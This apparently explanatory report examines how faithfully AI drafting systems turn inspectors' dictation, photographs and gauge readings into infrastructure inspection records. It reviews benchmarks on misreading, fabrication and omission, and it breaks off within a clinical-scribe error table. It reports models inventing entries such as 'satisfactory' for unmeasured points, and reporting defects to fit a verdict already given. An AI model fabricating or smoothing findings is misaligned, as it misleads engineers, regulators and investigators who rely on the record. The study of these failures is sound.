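# Faithfulness of AI-Drafted Inspection and Maintenance Records in Critical Infrastructure

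## How inspection records are made and where language models enter

An inspection or maintenance record is the signed or filed account of an inspection, a test or a maintenance job. Operators of power plants, pipelines, railways, bridges and aircraft produce them in large numbers. The core is much the same everywhere: the condition the inspector found, the work done, and the condition left behind. Records also include the measurements, the limits that apply to them, the date, and the name and signature of whoever did the job. NBAA, the US business-aviation association, reported on a talk in which the speaker covered some three dozen rules for aircraft logbook entries and told technicians, "Where you put a decimal point is important."

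Most people who depend on an inspection record did not see the equipment when it was inspected. The next inspector compares new readings with the old ones. An engineer uses both to set the date of the next inspection. The regulator checks whether the operator did what the law requires. If something breaks, an accident investigator may read the record years later, when the inspector may have retired and the part can no longer be examined intact.

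Language models, the kind of AI that produces text, can turn an inspector's dictation and notes into such a record. The text will usually read well, but it may not agree with what the inspector saw and measured.

### An invented case: one pipe, two points

An inspector checks the wall of a steel pipe with an ultrasonic gauge at two marked points, A and B. Three years ago the wall at point A was 8.1 mm thick. It must not fall below 6.0 mm. Near point A is a flange, a bolted joint between two lengths of pipe. The inspector dictates:

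> Point A, six point eight. Couldn't get to point B, there's a support in the way. Some moisture at the flange, probably condensation. No work done, left it as it was.

This dictation and the earlier record, which contains the old reading and the limit, are the *source evidence*, the material a person or system uses to write the draft. A faithful record of the visit could look like this.

| Entry in the record | Source evidence |
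|---|---|
| Wall thickness at point A: 6.8 mm | Dictation |
| Previous reading at point A, three years ago: 8.1 mm | Earlier record |
| Minimum allowed thickness: 6.0 mm | Earlier record |
| Point B: NOT MEASURED, support in the way | Dictation |
| Moisture at flange; inspector's view: probably condensation | Dictation |
| Work done: none | Dictation |
| Condition left: as found | Dictation |

Point B has its own line because a *finding* is any one thing observed or measured, including that the inspector could not inspect something. The capitals are a *flag*, a visible mark that an entry is missing, uncertain or in conflict with other evidence. The record keeps the word "probably" and shows that this is the inspector's opinion. It should not include the line "cause of moisture not tested", even though that would look careful, because the inspector did not say whether the cause was tested.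 The wall at A has lost 1.3 mm and has 0.8 mm to spare, and how soon someone should measure it again depends on how fast it is thinning.

### From observation to audit

An inspection record depends on what the inspector observes, and if the inspector misses moisture, no later step can recover it. But much of the text exists before the inspection starts. Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence*, mapped the process at US nuclear plants for Idaho National Laboratory. A job starts from an unexpected event, a planned upgrade or routine preventive maintenance. Staff screen the request if it came from an unexpected event, define the scope, assemble a package of procedures and data sheets, and schedule the work. Someone then does the job and documents the findings. Planners can build the package by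 updating an older one for similar work, so the inspector may already have wording from an earlier job when the inspection begins.

Capture turns the observation into dictation, notes, photographs and instrument readings. Some information is lost in this step because photographs show only part of the scene and hurried notes are abbreviated. Plant text is also messy. The problems Al Rashdan and colleagues had to clean up included "Bkr" for breaker, frequent misspellings, and words split by stray spaces when a utility moved its data from one system to another.

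Next, a *drafting system* writes the draft. It consists of the language model and the software that feeds the model evidence and stores its text. The system has to choose what to include, expand the abbreviations and fit everything into the operator's form. If the form has a box for the thickness at point B, the system must either fill it or leave it visibly empty.

The *filer*, the person who did the work and submits the record, often then checks the draft, and sometimes other people review it afterwards. EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), from the US utilities' research institute, describes the layers of review for condition reports, in which nuclear plant staff document potential problems. The writer's immediate manager usually reviews the report for quality, accuracy and severity, and a group of more senior managers may review it again. These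 checks are useful, but a manager who was not at the pipe can judge whether the text is clear and the severity plausible much more easily than whether anyone reached point B.

When someone signs the draft, it becomes the record and carries their name. After that, readers will mostly have the record without the dictation.

Errors spread when records are reused. The next inspector and the engineer read the record, and increasingly software does too. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2026), in *Informing Plant Asset Reliability and Availability Through AI-Driven Analysis of Operator Logs*, used AI to extract equipment reliability data from nuclear plant operators' logs. McKinsey's *The generative AI opportunity in airline maintenance* reports that an unnamed US airline maintenance operation is experimenting with tools that extract failure patterns from maintenance logs and set up planned tasks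 automatically. Preparing text for such analysis can remove more detail. The cleaning steps that Al Rashdan and colleagues list include deleting very short records as meaningless and reducing words to their basic forms, which removes the difference between "valve leaked" and "valve leaks".

An auditor or investigator follows the chain backwards from a statement in the record to its source. This works only if someone kept the *provenance*, meaning the stored link from each statement to the evidence, the model version and the person behind it. The right-hand column of the table above shows provenance in a crude form.

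### Faithfulness, accuracy and two ways to count errors

*Faithfulness* is agreement between the record and its source evidence, with nothing added, lost or changed in meaning. *Accuracy* is agreement between the record and the real state of the equipment. A record can have either property without the other. If the gauge was set wrongly and the steel at point A is really 6.4 mm thick, a record of 6.8 mm is faithful but inaccurate, and comparing it with the dictation will not reveal the error. If a draft describes point B as "satisfactory" without support from the dictation, and B happens to be in good condition, the draft is accurate but unfaithful.

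A reviewer can check faithfulness at a desk by comparing the record with the evidence, while checking accuracy may require another visit to the pipe. Faithfulness is also a fairer standard for a drafting system, which does not inspect the pipe itself, although a good system can point out where two pieces of evidence disagree.

Records depart from their evidence in several ways. A *fabrication* is a statement that no source evidence supports, such as "gauge calibrated before use" in the pipe record. An *omission* is a finding that the record leaves out. *Smoothing* makes an unusual finding more ordinary in value, wording or severity, for example by changing "probably condensation" to "condensation" or by recording a wall that has lost 1.3 mm as "thickness acceptable". *Deference* is adopting the filer's conclusion when other source evidence points against it, such as attributing the moisture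 to condensation even if a photograph showed a rust-coloured trail running down from the flange bolts.

Two simple measures cover much of this:

- unsupported share = record statements without support ÷ all statements in the record
- missing share = source findings absent from the record ÷ all findings in the source evidence

A draft might match the faithful record except that it omits point B and adds the line about calibration. One of its seven statements is unsupported, so the unsupported share is 1/7, or about 14%. It omits one of the four findings in the source evidence (two thickness readings, the unreachable point and the moisture), so the missing share is 25%. A changed value counts in both measures. If 6.8 mm is changed to 8.6 mm, for example, both shares rise because the new figure is unsupported and the old one is missing.

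Both measures are easy to calculate, but counting the items is harder. "All points within limits" is one statement, but it may cover forty measurements. The list of findings has to come straight from the evidence, preferably compiled by somebody who has not read the draft and so has not been influenced by what it omits. Both measures can fail to detect deference, because the dictation does support "condensation", and the rust-coloured trail counts as missing only if someone listed it.

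Both shares also treat every error alike, which is a serious defect in safety work. Suppose an inspection covers 40 points, of which 39 are sound and one is close to its limit. Leaving out any one of them gives a missing share of 2.5%. If each sound point has a weight of 1 and the one near its limit has a weight of 20, the missing share becomes the missing weight divided by the total weight of 59. Leaving out a sound point then gives 1.7%, and leaving out the one near its limit gives 34%. The unsupported share should be weighted too, since an invented remark about the weather does less harm than an invented reading. The weights are a matter of judgement, so an engineer who knows what a wrong entry would lead to should set them before anyone scores a draft.

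### What is in use in 2026

The best-documented uses of language models around infrastructure records are in US nuclear power, and most of them find or sort text that people have already written. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted, according to long extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). These figures give little indication of whether people or AI tools write the inspection records.

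The most widely available of these tools is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which is a document search tool with a chat interface. The startup Atomic Canyon built it with three industry bodies and launched it across the fleet in August 2026, after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two parts, largely in the company's words. One answers questions using regulatory guides, standards and technical reports. The other searches operating experience, the industry's reports of what went wrong elsewhere.

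A third part, for troubleshooting, would come closer to writing. The March EPRI slides *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) described it as producing plans for dealing with degraded components and scheduled it for the second quarter. It was still in development in August.

Atomic Canyon's other product, Neutron, works inside a single plant. Diablo Canyon in California was to start using it in early 2025, which Utility Dive reported would be the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The utility's stated goal was to cut document retrieval time from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that the work there was continuing in August 2026. Atomic Canyon says Neutron connects to a station's own procedures, maintenance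 history and engineering records. This kind of search can still affect faithfulness, because a retrieved record can become source evidence for the next one. If the 8.1 mm in the pipe's earlier record were a typing error, good search would retrieve the error faster, and the new record could repeat it.

A nuclear plant's corrective action programme collects condition reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems. When the programme is automated, software makes some of the decisions about these records. EPRI's 2022 guide, which the vendor Nuclearn prepared under contract, explains how machine learning can decide whether a report describes a condition adverse to quality, which group should own it, and what the first actions should be. The software should handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to people. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* estimates the time saved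 by assuming about 40 condition reports a day, 15 minutes of manual screening for each, and automatic screening of about half. On those assumptions, the software saves five hours a day, and about 20 reports a day skip manual screening.

The consultancy ScottMadden goes further in *AI in Nuclear Operations*, asking whether every condition report still needs to reach the screening committee. The screening software's only information about the pipe is the report's wording. It could well route "moisture, condensation" differently from "moisture, source unknown", and confidently worded reports may be the ones no committee member reads. Automated screening therefore makes smoothing riskier, even when people write every word themselves.

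Evidence for tools that write the record is thinner. ScottMadden, which has tracked more than 60 AI deployments at more than ten US nuclear operators, mentions that generative AI speeds up drafting and search but does not single out field records. Nuclearn says its products help plants file paperwork with the federal government more quickly. It told Appleyard, in *Working smarter in nuclear*, that users verify the output, edit it as needed and review it before submission. This is a vendor's description of drafting with human review, and it does not establish that inspectors use the product to write up their field findings. Staff at the utility Southern Nuclear have built their own assistants on Microsoft Copilot. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025), the company's own account, reports more than 850 active Copilot users and describes assistants that look up operating experience and safety rules and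 help write improvement plans, but its examples do not include inspection write-ups.

Language models can produce long technical documents for the nuclear industry. In a US Department of Energy demonstration, a tool from the company Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day, using preliminary safety documents. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that this would normally take a team four to six weeks, and that an expert reviewer found the result consistent with a "Revision 0 document", or first version. The tool worked from finished documents, whereas a field record starts with a worker using a gauge and a phone.

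Al Rashdan and colleagues judged in August 2024 that AI for generating, reviewing and structuring text was not yet ready for deployment in nuclear work management, while AI for classification and comparison was further along. That judgment is more than two years old and is weak evidence about current models. They also put the cost of planning at $7.79 million per reactor unit per year and that of the post-execution phase at $0.16 million, which may better explain where the tools were first used. The post-execution figure leaves out record-keeping done during the job, but a vendor looking for savings would still start with planning.

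AI is also moving into the earlier steps of the chain. Czeszumska (2026), in *AI in Action*, presented EPRI software that screens ultrasonic test data and directs examiners to the regions that need closer review. The software uses computer vision and does not generate text. The same slides describe a project that automatically transcribes recordings of plant staff describing their experience. Dictated records are captured in the same way, but this project has a different purpose.

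In rail, Princeton Consultants (2026) found that generative AI and language models had the highest adoption of any AI technology in spring 2025, at 42%, but this figure covers every use from customer service to administration. One product closer to inspection is the vendor VisioStack's AI search over track inspection data, which Progressive Railroading describes from the company's account.

Aviation has more products, and the publicly described ones mostly read records rather than write them. A Lufthansa Technik tool assigns logbook entries to the right aircraft system so that repeated defects stand out, according to Aviation Week's *Lufthansa Technik Debuts Aviatar’s First AI Tool*. The vendor Bluetail (2026) says its software arranges scanned logbooks, including handwritten ones, into a timeline. Bjerregaard, in *MRO Industry Expands Potential AI Use Cases*, mentions a project at the maintenance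 company AFI KLM E&M that helps technicians find parts and documentation. *Quantifying Safety-II in aviation maintenance* (2026) reports a trial in an aircraft maintenance shop that came closer to writing records, but the system scored electronic log text for ambiguity and completeness, among other things, rather than composing it. The trial introduced the system in phases called "Assist" and "Nudge".

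None of these rail and aviation examples is a confirmed case of a language model writing the inspection record. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen in those industries, or in pipelines and bridges, because an inspector can paste notes into a general-purpose assistant and copy the result into the record even if no vendor has announced a product for this.

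## Reading photographs, instruments and speech

An inspection can produce many photographs and several minutes of dictation. Before a drafting system can use them, software has to turn pictures into descriptions, needle positions into numbers and speech into text. In some systems, separate programs do this and pass the text to the model that writes the entry. In others, a single vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, writes the entry directly from the photograph. It divides the image into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and generates the entry piece by piece from those numbers and the text prompt. It can describe a gauge fluently without having measured the needle's angle.

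Mistakes in reading photographs, instruments or speech are hard to see later. If the inspector says "six point eight" and the transcript reads "six point three", the draft will give the wall thickness at point A as 6.3 mm. A reviewer who compares the draft with the transcript will find it faithful, even though it is wrong. Only someone who plays the recording can catch the error. The recording is therefore the source evidence, because the transcript is already a kind of draft. An operator who deletes the audio or the photographs once the text exists makes this check impossible.

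### Photographs of finished work

*REALITYBENCH* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 vision-language models document physical work. Real field photographs are mostly private, and a single human label may cover thousands of them, so it is often unclear what a model should conclude from any one picture. The team, at the company Relantic, instead used 3D graphics software to build eleven scenes, seven from rooftop solar installation and four from vehicle repair, and rendered 1,378 images from them. The software records the position of every bolt and the height of every solar panel, so it can label the correct answers exactly. The images imitate phone photographs, and some are out of focus or blurred by simulated hand shake.

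For each image, a model had to judge whether the photograph was adequate proof of the work and then report what it showed, such as the number on a tape measure. Nearly all the scores for these reports come from the 547 images with an adequate view, so they mostly measure performance on good photographs.

The models read most text accurately. Of the ten kinds of printed or displayed text tested, eight had average scores between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1.00 means every answer was right. The averages were lower for the 17-character vehicle identification number (0.59) and the digits on an electronic angle gauge (0.66). Some models did far better on both, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 0.89 and 0.95. The angle gauge result matters for the pipe because an ultrasonic thickness gauge usually shows its reading as digits too.

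Measurements, small parts and spatial relations were much harder. The table gives the share of correct answers. A lag bolt is the heavy screw that fixes a bracket to the roof.

| What the model had to report | Average of 26 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a lag bolt is present | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Severity of vehicle damage, on three levels | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Whether a wire touches the roof | 0.57 | 0.74 |
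| Whether a tape measure leans | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| True gap between panel and roof, within 1/4 inch | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Number on the tape, within 1/8 inch | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the yes-or-no questions, so the average model is only slightly better than chance at telling whether a wire touches the roof. An eighth of an inch is about 3 mm, a tolerance that someone standing next to the tape could meet without much difficulty.

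The models labeled upright tapes as tilted 75% of the time, and more often when the camera was rolled to one side. They seem to use the tape's angle in the picture instead of its angle to the panel. They did worst on close-ups with little roof in view, yet an inspector would naturally take a close-up to make the numbers legible.

Rendered images could be unrepresentative, so the team also tested 22 of the models on real photographs. The tape-reading test used 133 readings from 84 pictures of everyday objects. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, read 44% of them to within 1/8 inch. Averaging the published results gives about 18% for all 22 models, compared with 12% for the same models on rendered tapes, so the real task was somewhat easier but still very hard. Models that did well on rendered images also tended to do well on real ones, both in reading tapes and in judging which side of a car is visible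 and how severe the damage is.

These results cover two trades, neither of which involves power plants, railways or pipelines. The models saw single still images and had no special training for the job. I expect the weakness with small parts to extend to others, such as missing rail fasteners, because nothing about it is specific to solar panels, but the exact rates will differ.

### Deciding whether a photograph is good enough

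A drafting system that could recognise an inadequate photograph could prompt the inspector to take another before leaving the site. For this task, Perrault and colleagues report a miss rate, which is the share of adequate photographs that a model rejects, and a false-accept rate, which is the share of inadequate ones that it accepts.

GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, rejected 32% of the adequate photographs (misses) and accepted 12% of the inadequate ones (false accepts). Across all 26 models, the miss rate ranged from 21% to 59% and the false-accept rate from 9% to 40%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-accept rates. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest false-accept rate but rejected 59% of the adequate photographs, while the small model LFM2.5-VL-3B rejected only 21% of them but accepted 40% of the inadequate ones.

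Suppose inspectors submit 900 adequate photographs and 100 inadequate ones. At GPT-6 Astra's error rates, the system would ask them to retake 288 of the adequate photographs and would accept 12 of the inadequate ones. Inspectors who get that many unnecessary requests may start to override every request.

The rates depend on a scoring program that is stricter than people. In a check on 95 images, the program rejected 71, of which most human raters had accepted 13. If the majority's judgments were scored against the program in the same way as a model's, they would have a false-accept rate of about 18% and a miss rate of about 17%. GPT-6 Astra's false-accept rate is therefore not alarming by human standards, though the model rejects more good photographs than the majority of raters would.

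Models also gave worse answers when the photograph was poor. On randomly positioned shots, their average score for reporting what the image showed was 0.71 when the view was adequate and 0.50 when it was not. The instructions required a best reading even from an inadequate photograph, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would leave an entry blank if the form allowed it.

Most of the wrong rejections that the team could trace included a misreading. In 97% of the rejections of good tape photographs, the model reported that the tape was tilted. The model may have misread the tape, or it may have rejected the photograph for some other reason and then reported a defect to match. The second is possible because the verdict came first in the answer, and a language model generates each part of an answer partly from what it has already written.

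To test whether giving the verdict first affected the answers, the team put 150 images to nine models again, once with the verdict last and once with no verdict. They also repeated the original question to measure how much the answers vary by chance. For seven models, the number of reported defects did not change beyond this chance variation, so these models really do misread the scene. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, reported 58 defects with the verdict first and 56 without one. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reported 125 defects with the verdict first, 103 with it last and 66 without it, and Gemma 4 31B reported 92 with the verdict first and 78 without it.

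Many inspection forms have a box for "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". With some cheaper models, where that box appears in the prompt could change the findings. The simplest precaution is to ask for the findings in a separate request, before there is a verdict.

### Dials and moving needles

Reading a dial takes several steps. The reader has to find the needle, work out what each mark is worth, estimate where the needle lies between marks and add the unit. For an evenly spaced dial,

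reading = lowest value + (needle angle from the lowest mark ÷ full sweep) × range

A hypothetical pressure gauge runs from 0 to 10 bar over a sweep of 270 degrees. If the needle is 178 degrees from zero, the pressure is 178/270 × 10, or about 6.6 bar. With a mark every 0.2 bar, neighbouring marks are only 5.4 degrees apart, so a small error in locating the needle changes the reading by a whole mark. Misjudging the scale causes a larger error. The needle is three marks past 6, so a model that takes each mark to be worth 0.1 bar will report 6.3 bar instead of 6.6.

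*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on MeasureBench, a benchmark of 1,272 real and 1,170 synthetic images of instruments. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2% of the real images and 26.3% of the synthetic ones correctly. It named the correct unit on 96% of the real images, and it correctly read 80% of the digital displays but only 32% of the dials. Adding instructions on how to read each type of instrument raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, which suggests that the errors came from poor visual perception rather than missing knowledge of the procedure.

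Misread dial values are often plausible, and a reading that is one mark off will pass most range checks. Lin and colleagues found that one small model's answers clustered at multiples of ten, although the true readings were spread fairly evenly. A similar bias can make a model report the usual number of bolts on a flange instead of the number in the photograph.

MeasureBench tested models from 2025, which are now old. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and closer to infrastructure. It contains 2,922 tasks from real industrial monitoring, with instruments for oil level, oil temperature, leakage current and the pressure of SF6, an insulating gas in high-voltage equipment. The best of 24 models got both the value and the unit right in 25.7% of the tasks, even though this figure takes the best of five runs.

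Awkward camera angles accounted for 21% of the wrong values, partial obstructions for 18%, and combinations of problems for 37%. On oil-level gauges, many answers contained stray words from the scene, such as "STOP", instead of a level. Shen and colleagues also included images in which the needle, scale or liquid surface was hidden, and models often still gave a confident value, which would look like any other reading in the record.

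Other results are far better. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google DeepMind's model for robots correctly read 86% of the instruments in the company's test, compared with 23% for its predecessor. The model reached 93% when it could zoom in and run code to calculate proportions. The test grew out of work with Boston Dynamics, whose robot Spot photographs gauges in industrial facilities.

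The gap between 26% and 93% probably has several causes, including differences in the models and the images. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model without the robot training, reached 67% on Google's test, so that test may be easier than InSituMeasure. But zooming in and calculating address the steps at which MeasureBench found models failing, so I would take the improvement seriously. An operator can measure a model's accuracy at its own site by photographing a few hundred of its gauges, having two people read each one, and comparing their readings with the model's.

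Software built for a single type of gauge is another option. In *Digitization of Analogue Gauges using Computer Vision*, Mutonkole, Ajayi and Isafiade (2026) reached 97.3% accuracy on pressure gauges with a range of 0 to 10 bar. But such readers can fail on unfamiliar equipment. When Lin and colleagues tried two older specialist systems on the dials in MeasureBench, the better one read 8.5% of the real images correctly. A specialist reader could be a reasonable choice for a plant with hundreds of identical gauges, but it is a poor one for an inspector who meets a different gauge at every stop.

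Models also struggle to read moving needles. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Google 54 videos of instruments whose readings changed smoothly. To pass, a model's readings had to stay within 5% of the range on average and follow the movement closely. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, and only in two settings of one instrument. A common failure was repeating an old value while the needle kept moving. In an inspection record, this error would make a drifting pressure look steady.

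### Cracks, stains and shadows

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?*, tested models on 487 photographs of building facades with cracks, lost material, stains, and things on the surface such as plants or graffiti. The models were fairly good at naming what was there, with a best score of 0.84 on F1, a measure that is high only if a model finds most of the defects and most of what it reports is real. They were much worse at marking where a defect was, with a best score of 0.42.

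A model can find most defects and still report many that do not exist. Gemini 3 Flash found 97% of the defect types present, but 43% of the types it named were absent from the photograph. If a drafting system copied its answers, the record would rarely omit a type of damage but would often include one that the photograph did not show.

Counts were typically off by about one for each type of defect. Even an error this small matters because inspectors compare records over time. If this year's record shows four cracks and last year's shows three, an engineer will want to know whether the fourth is new, but a miscount in either year could produce the same difference.

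Zhong and colleagues asked their questions in a running conversation, so each answer became part of the input for the next. A model that misnamed a defect at the start sometimes marked the right place later but still used the wrong name. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's verdicts affected its findings similarly.

*Training-Free Tunnel Defect Inspection and Engineering Interpretation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how tunnel backgrounds cause errors, since shadows can resemble cracks and models can confuse construction joints with structural defects. The paper's system refines the outline of each suspected defect and passes its type, position and size to the model that writes the report.

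A model may judge a photograph correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Perrault and colleagues repeated their original question on the 150 rendered solar images. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer about whether a defect was present for 15 images, GPT-5.6 Sol for 25 and Claude Sonnet 5 for 8. A trial that shows each photograph to a model only once cannot detect this inconsistency.

### Speech

None of these benchmarks covers dictation, so their error rates don't measure how often a transcript is wrong. A speech recogniser chooses words partly by their sound and partly by which words usually follow one another. The sound is enough to identify most words in a quiet office, but noise from a running pump makes the recogniser rely more on usual word sequences. It is then more likely to mistake an unusual word for a common one, such as "spalling" for "falling".

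Spoken part numbers are hard to transcribe because B, D, P and T sound alike, and it is often unclear from the rest of the sentence which letter was said. Numbers that sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty", cause the same problem.

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

It treats all words alike, which makes it a poor guide to safety. Suppose an inspector tests a valve and dictates these 16 words (the case is invented):

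> Isolation valve did not seal when closed. Handwheel took fifteen turns. No leak at the packing.

The word error rate is 1/16, or about 6%, whether the recogniser drops "the" or "not". Dropping "the" doesn't change the meaning, but dropping "not" makes the transcript read "Isolation valve did seal when closed". The drafting system then changes this to "Isolation valve sealed when closed", so the record shows a pass for a valve that failed, without the slightly odd "did seal" that might have made a reviewer suspicious.

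The two measures from the previous section detect this error only when the draft is compared with the recording. One of the draft's three statements is then unsupported and one of the three findings is missing, whereas a comparison with the transcript shows no unsupported statements and no missing findings.

A misheard digit can do the same. If the inspector at the pipe had said "five point eight" and the transcript had shown "six point eight", a wall below its 6.0 mm limit would have appeared sound. A reading of 6.8 mm would also have looked plausible next to the 8.1 mm from three years earlier. A transcript showing "nine point eight" would have been safer, because steel pipes don't grow thicker and a comparison with the old record would have exposed the mistake.

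Speech recognisers that generate text word by word can also produce words when nobody is speaking. For example, an inspector might leave the recorder running while climbing a ladder and capture a minute of footsteps and machine noise. Transcribing part of that noise as "thank you" is harmless, but if the system produces "looks fine", the draft may contain a finding that nobody made.

An operator that wants to know its risk should therefore test with recordings from its own sites and count errors in numbers, part names, identifiers and negations separately from other errors. The test should include long stretches without speech, where the correct transcript is empty.

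## Invented entries and missing findings

Even if the drafting system receives every photograph, dial reading and word correctly, the draft can contain findings that nobody made and omit findings that the inspector dictated. Fabrications often begin when the form has a field for information that the inspector did not provide. For example, the inspector may have been unable to reach point B, or may have forgotten to mention whether the gauge was calibrated.

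### How a required box produces a false entry

A language model generates text piece by piece, estimating how likely each possible next piece is. It learns these estimates from an enormous amount of text, in which forms mostly appear filled in. After "Condition:", "satisfactory" is far more common than "could not reach". Developers then train the model to follow instructions, and following an instruction to complete a form usually means putting something in every box.

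The software around the model can make this worse. Many drafting systems need the answer as a set of named fields that a database can store, and some block any text that does not fit a field. Suppose an invented form has a required field, "Condition at point B", that accepts only "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". The inspector said that a support was in the way. The model's estimates might look like this:

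| Possible entry | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 90% | – |
| Satisfactory | 8% | 80% |
| Unsatisfactory | 2% | 20% |

The software removes "not measured" and rescales the other two entries to add up to 100%, so "satisfactory" rises to 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 80%. The record will probably list point B as satisfactory, although nobody measured it and the model assigned the correct entry a much higher probability. The record doesn't include these probabilities, so the false entry looks the same as a real one.

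### Experiments with missing information

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how much the form itself contributes to fabrication. He gave thirteen models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but without the replies' text, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form with an option for missing evidence, and in a form with required fields and no such option. Any definite description of the reaction was a fabrication. The table gives the share of trials with a fabrication for six of the models.

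| Model | Prose | Form with a missing-evidence option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

When fields were required, ten of the thirteen models fabricated entries every time. In all 40 trials, instead of returning a form, Haiku wrote a paragraph explaining why it could not fill in the fields. This is honest, but software that expects a form would treat it as a fault.

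Invented entries were worst in fields with a closed list of answers. In another test, GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form about 20 customer calls that nobody had transcribed. It picked a customer mood from the list all 20 times, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the errors came from the missing evidence, not the form's difficulty. Inspection forms rely heavily on closed lists, such as pass or fail and severity grades.

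An option to report missing evidence helped GPT-5.5 and Opus, but all nine open-weight models, which an operator can run on its own computers, still fabricated entries in 60% to 100% of trials. Usman also ran five of the open-weight models with software that allowed only valid entries, including the missing-evidence answer. In 203 trials, these models never chose that answer for the three fields that described the reaction, but they chose it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy.

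Instructions not to invent content work better when a model writes prose than when it fills in a form. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested questions that the supplied reference material only partly covered. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%. But when Usman told models not to infer opinions and then gave them required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of six models, including Llama 3.1 8B. That test had only ten trials per model, but an operator that tests its instructions in a chat window and then connects the model to a form with required fields could lose the protection without noticing.

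None of these inputs came from an inspection. Usman expects similar results from incident reports but did not test them, and the rates vary with the subject. For example, Sonnet invented the reaction to a post in 90% of trials but never invented anything about the customers.

In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory asked seven models to extract 17 items, such as minimum flow and generating capacity, from 209 passages of US hydropower licences. The models could leave an item empty. When asked for all 17 items at once, the three smallest models found 95% to 99% of the values present in the passages, but only about a fifth of the values they entered were right. The largest model, Llama 70B, found 88%, and 59% of its entries were right. These figures are approximate because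 another language model produced the answer key.

The small models would have looked excellent on a test that checked only whether they found the licence values. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a value has recognisable features, such as a number followed by "MW", while missing information has none. To leave a field empty, a model has to determine that nothing in the passage belongs there, which small models seldom do.

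### Why missing findings are hard to notice

A reader can at least question a fabricated line such as "gauge calibrated before use." If the record omits point B, it still looks complete with one thickness reading, and the reader has no reason to ask about another. Even a reviewer who has the dictation can miss the omission, because checking each statement in the draft for support exposes fabrications but not findings missing from the draft.

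Language models also have difficulty noticing what is missing from a document. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them an original document and a shortened copy and asked what had been removed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models had F1 scores between 86% and 99.5% at finding inserted text, and on average 57% lower at finding deleted text. One proposed cause is attention, the mechanism that relates pieces of text to one another, because deleted text leaves nothing to relate to. The models did better when a marker showed where text had been deleted. *AbsenceBench* probably understates the problem, since in practice a checker rarely has a complete version of the same document to compare with the draft.

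Fox and colleagues tested AI checkers on 500 pairs of medical notes. Each pair had a clean note and a copy with one error. They removed a fact in 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202. Eight versions of a checker scored each note using the transcript of the consultation. The checkers scored the flawed copy lower than the clean note in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

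Omissions were hardest to find when another part of the note still mentioned the missing fact, and in those cases the best checker got 53% of pairs right. An inspection record that lists points A and B under "scope of work" but gives a result only for A could mislead a checker in the same way.

Detection improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete notes, while the best of the eight checkers that gave scores flagged 8% and 6.5%. That version still missed most omissions.

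People may be no worse at catching omissions than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught both at about the same rate, but only a quarter to a third of the time.

### Error rates in clinical notes

The best measurements of both errors come from studies of AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in California in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit.

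| Problem | Share of the 356 notes |
|---|---|
| Omission: something the physician would have included | 18% |
| Hallucination: something nobody discussed | 11.5% |
| Accidental inclusion: something discussed but wrongly recorded or attributed | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |

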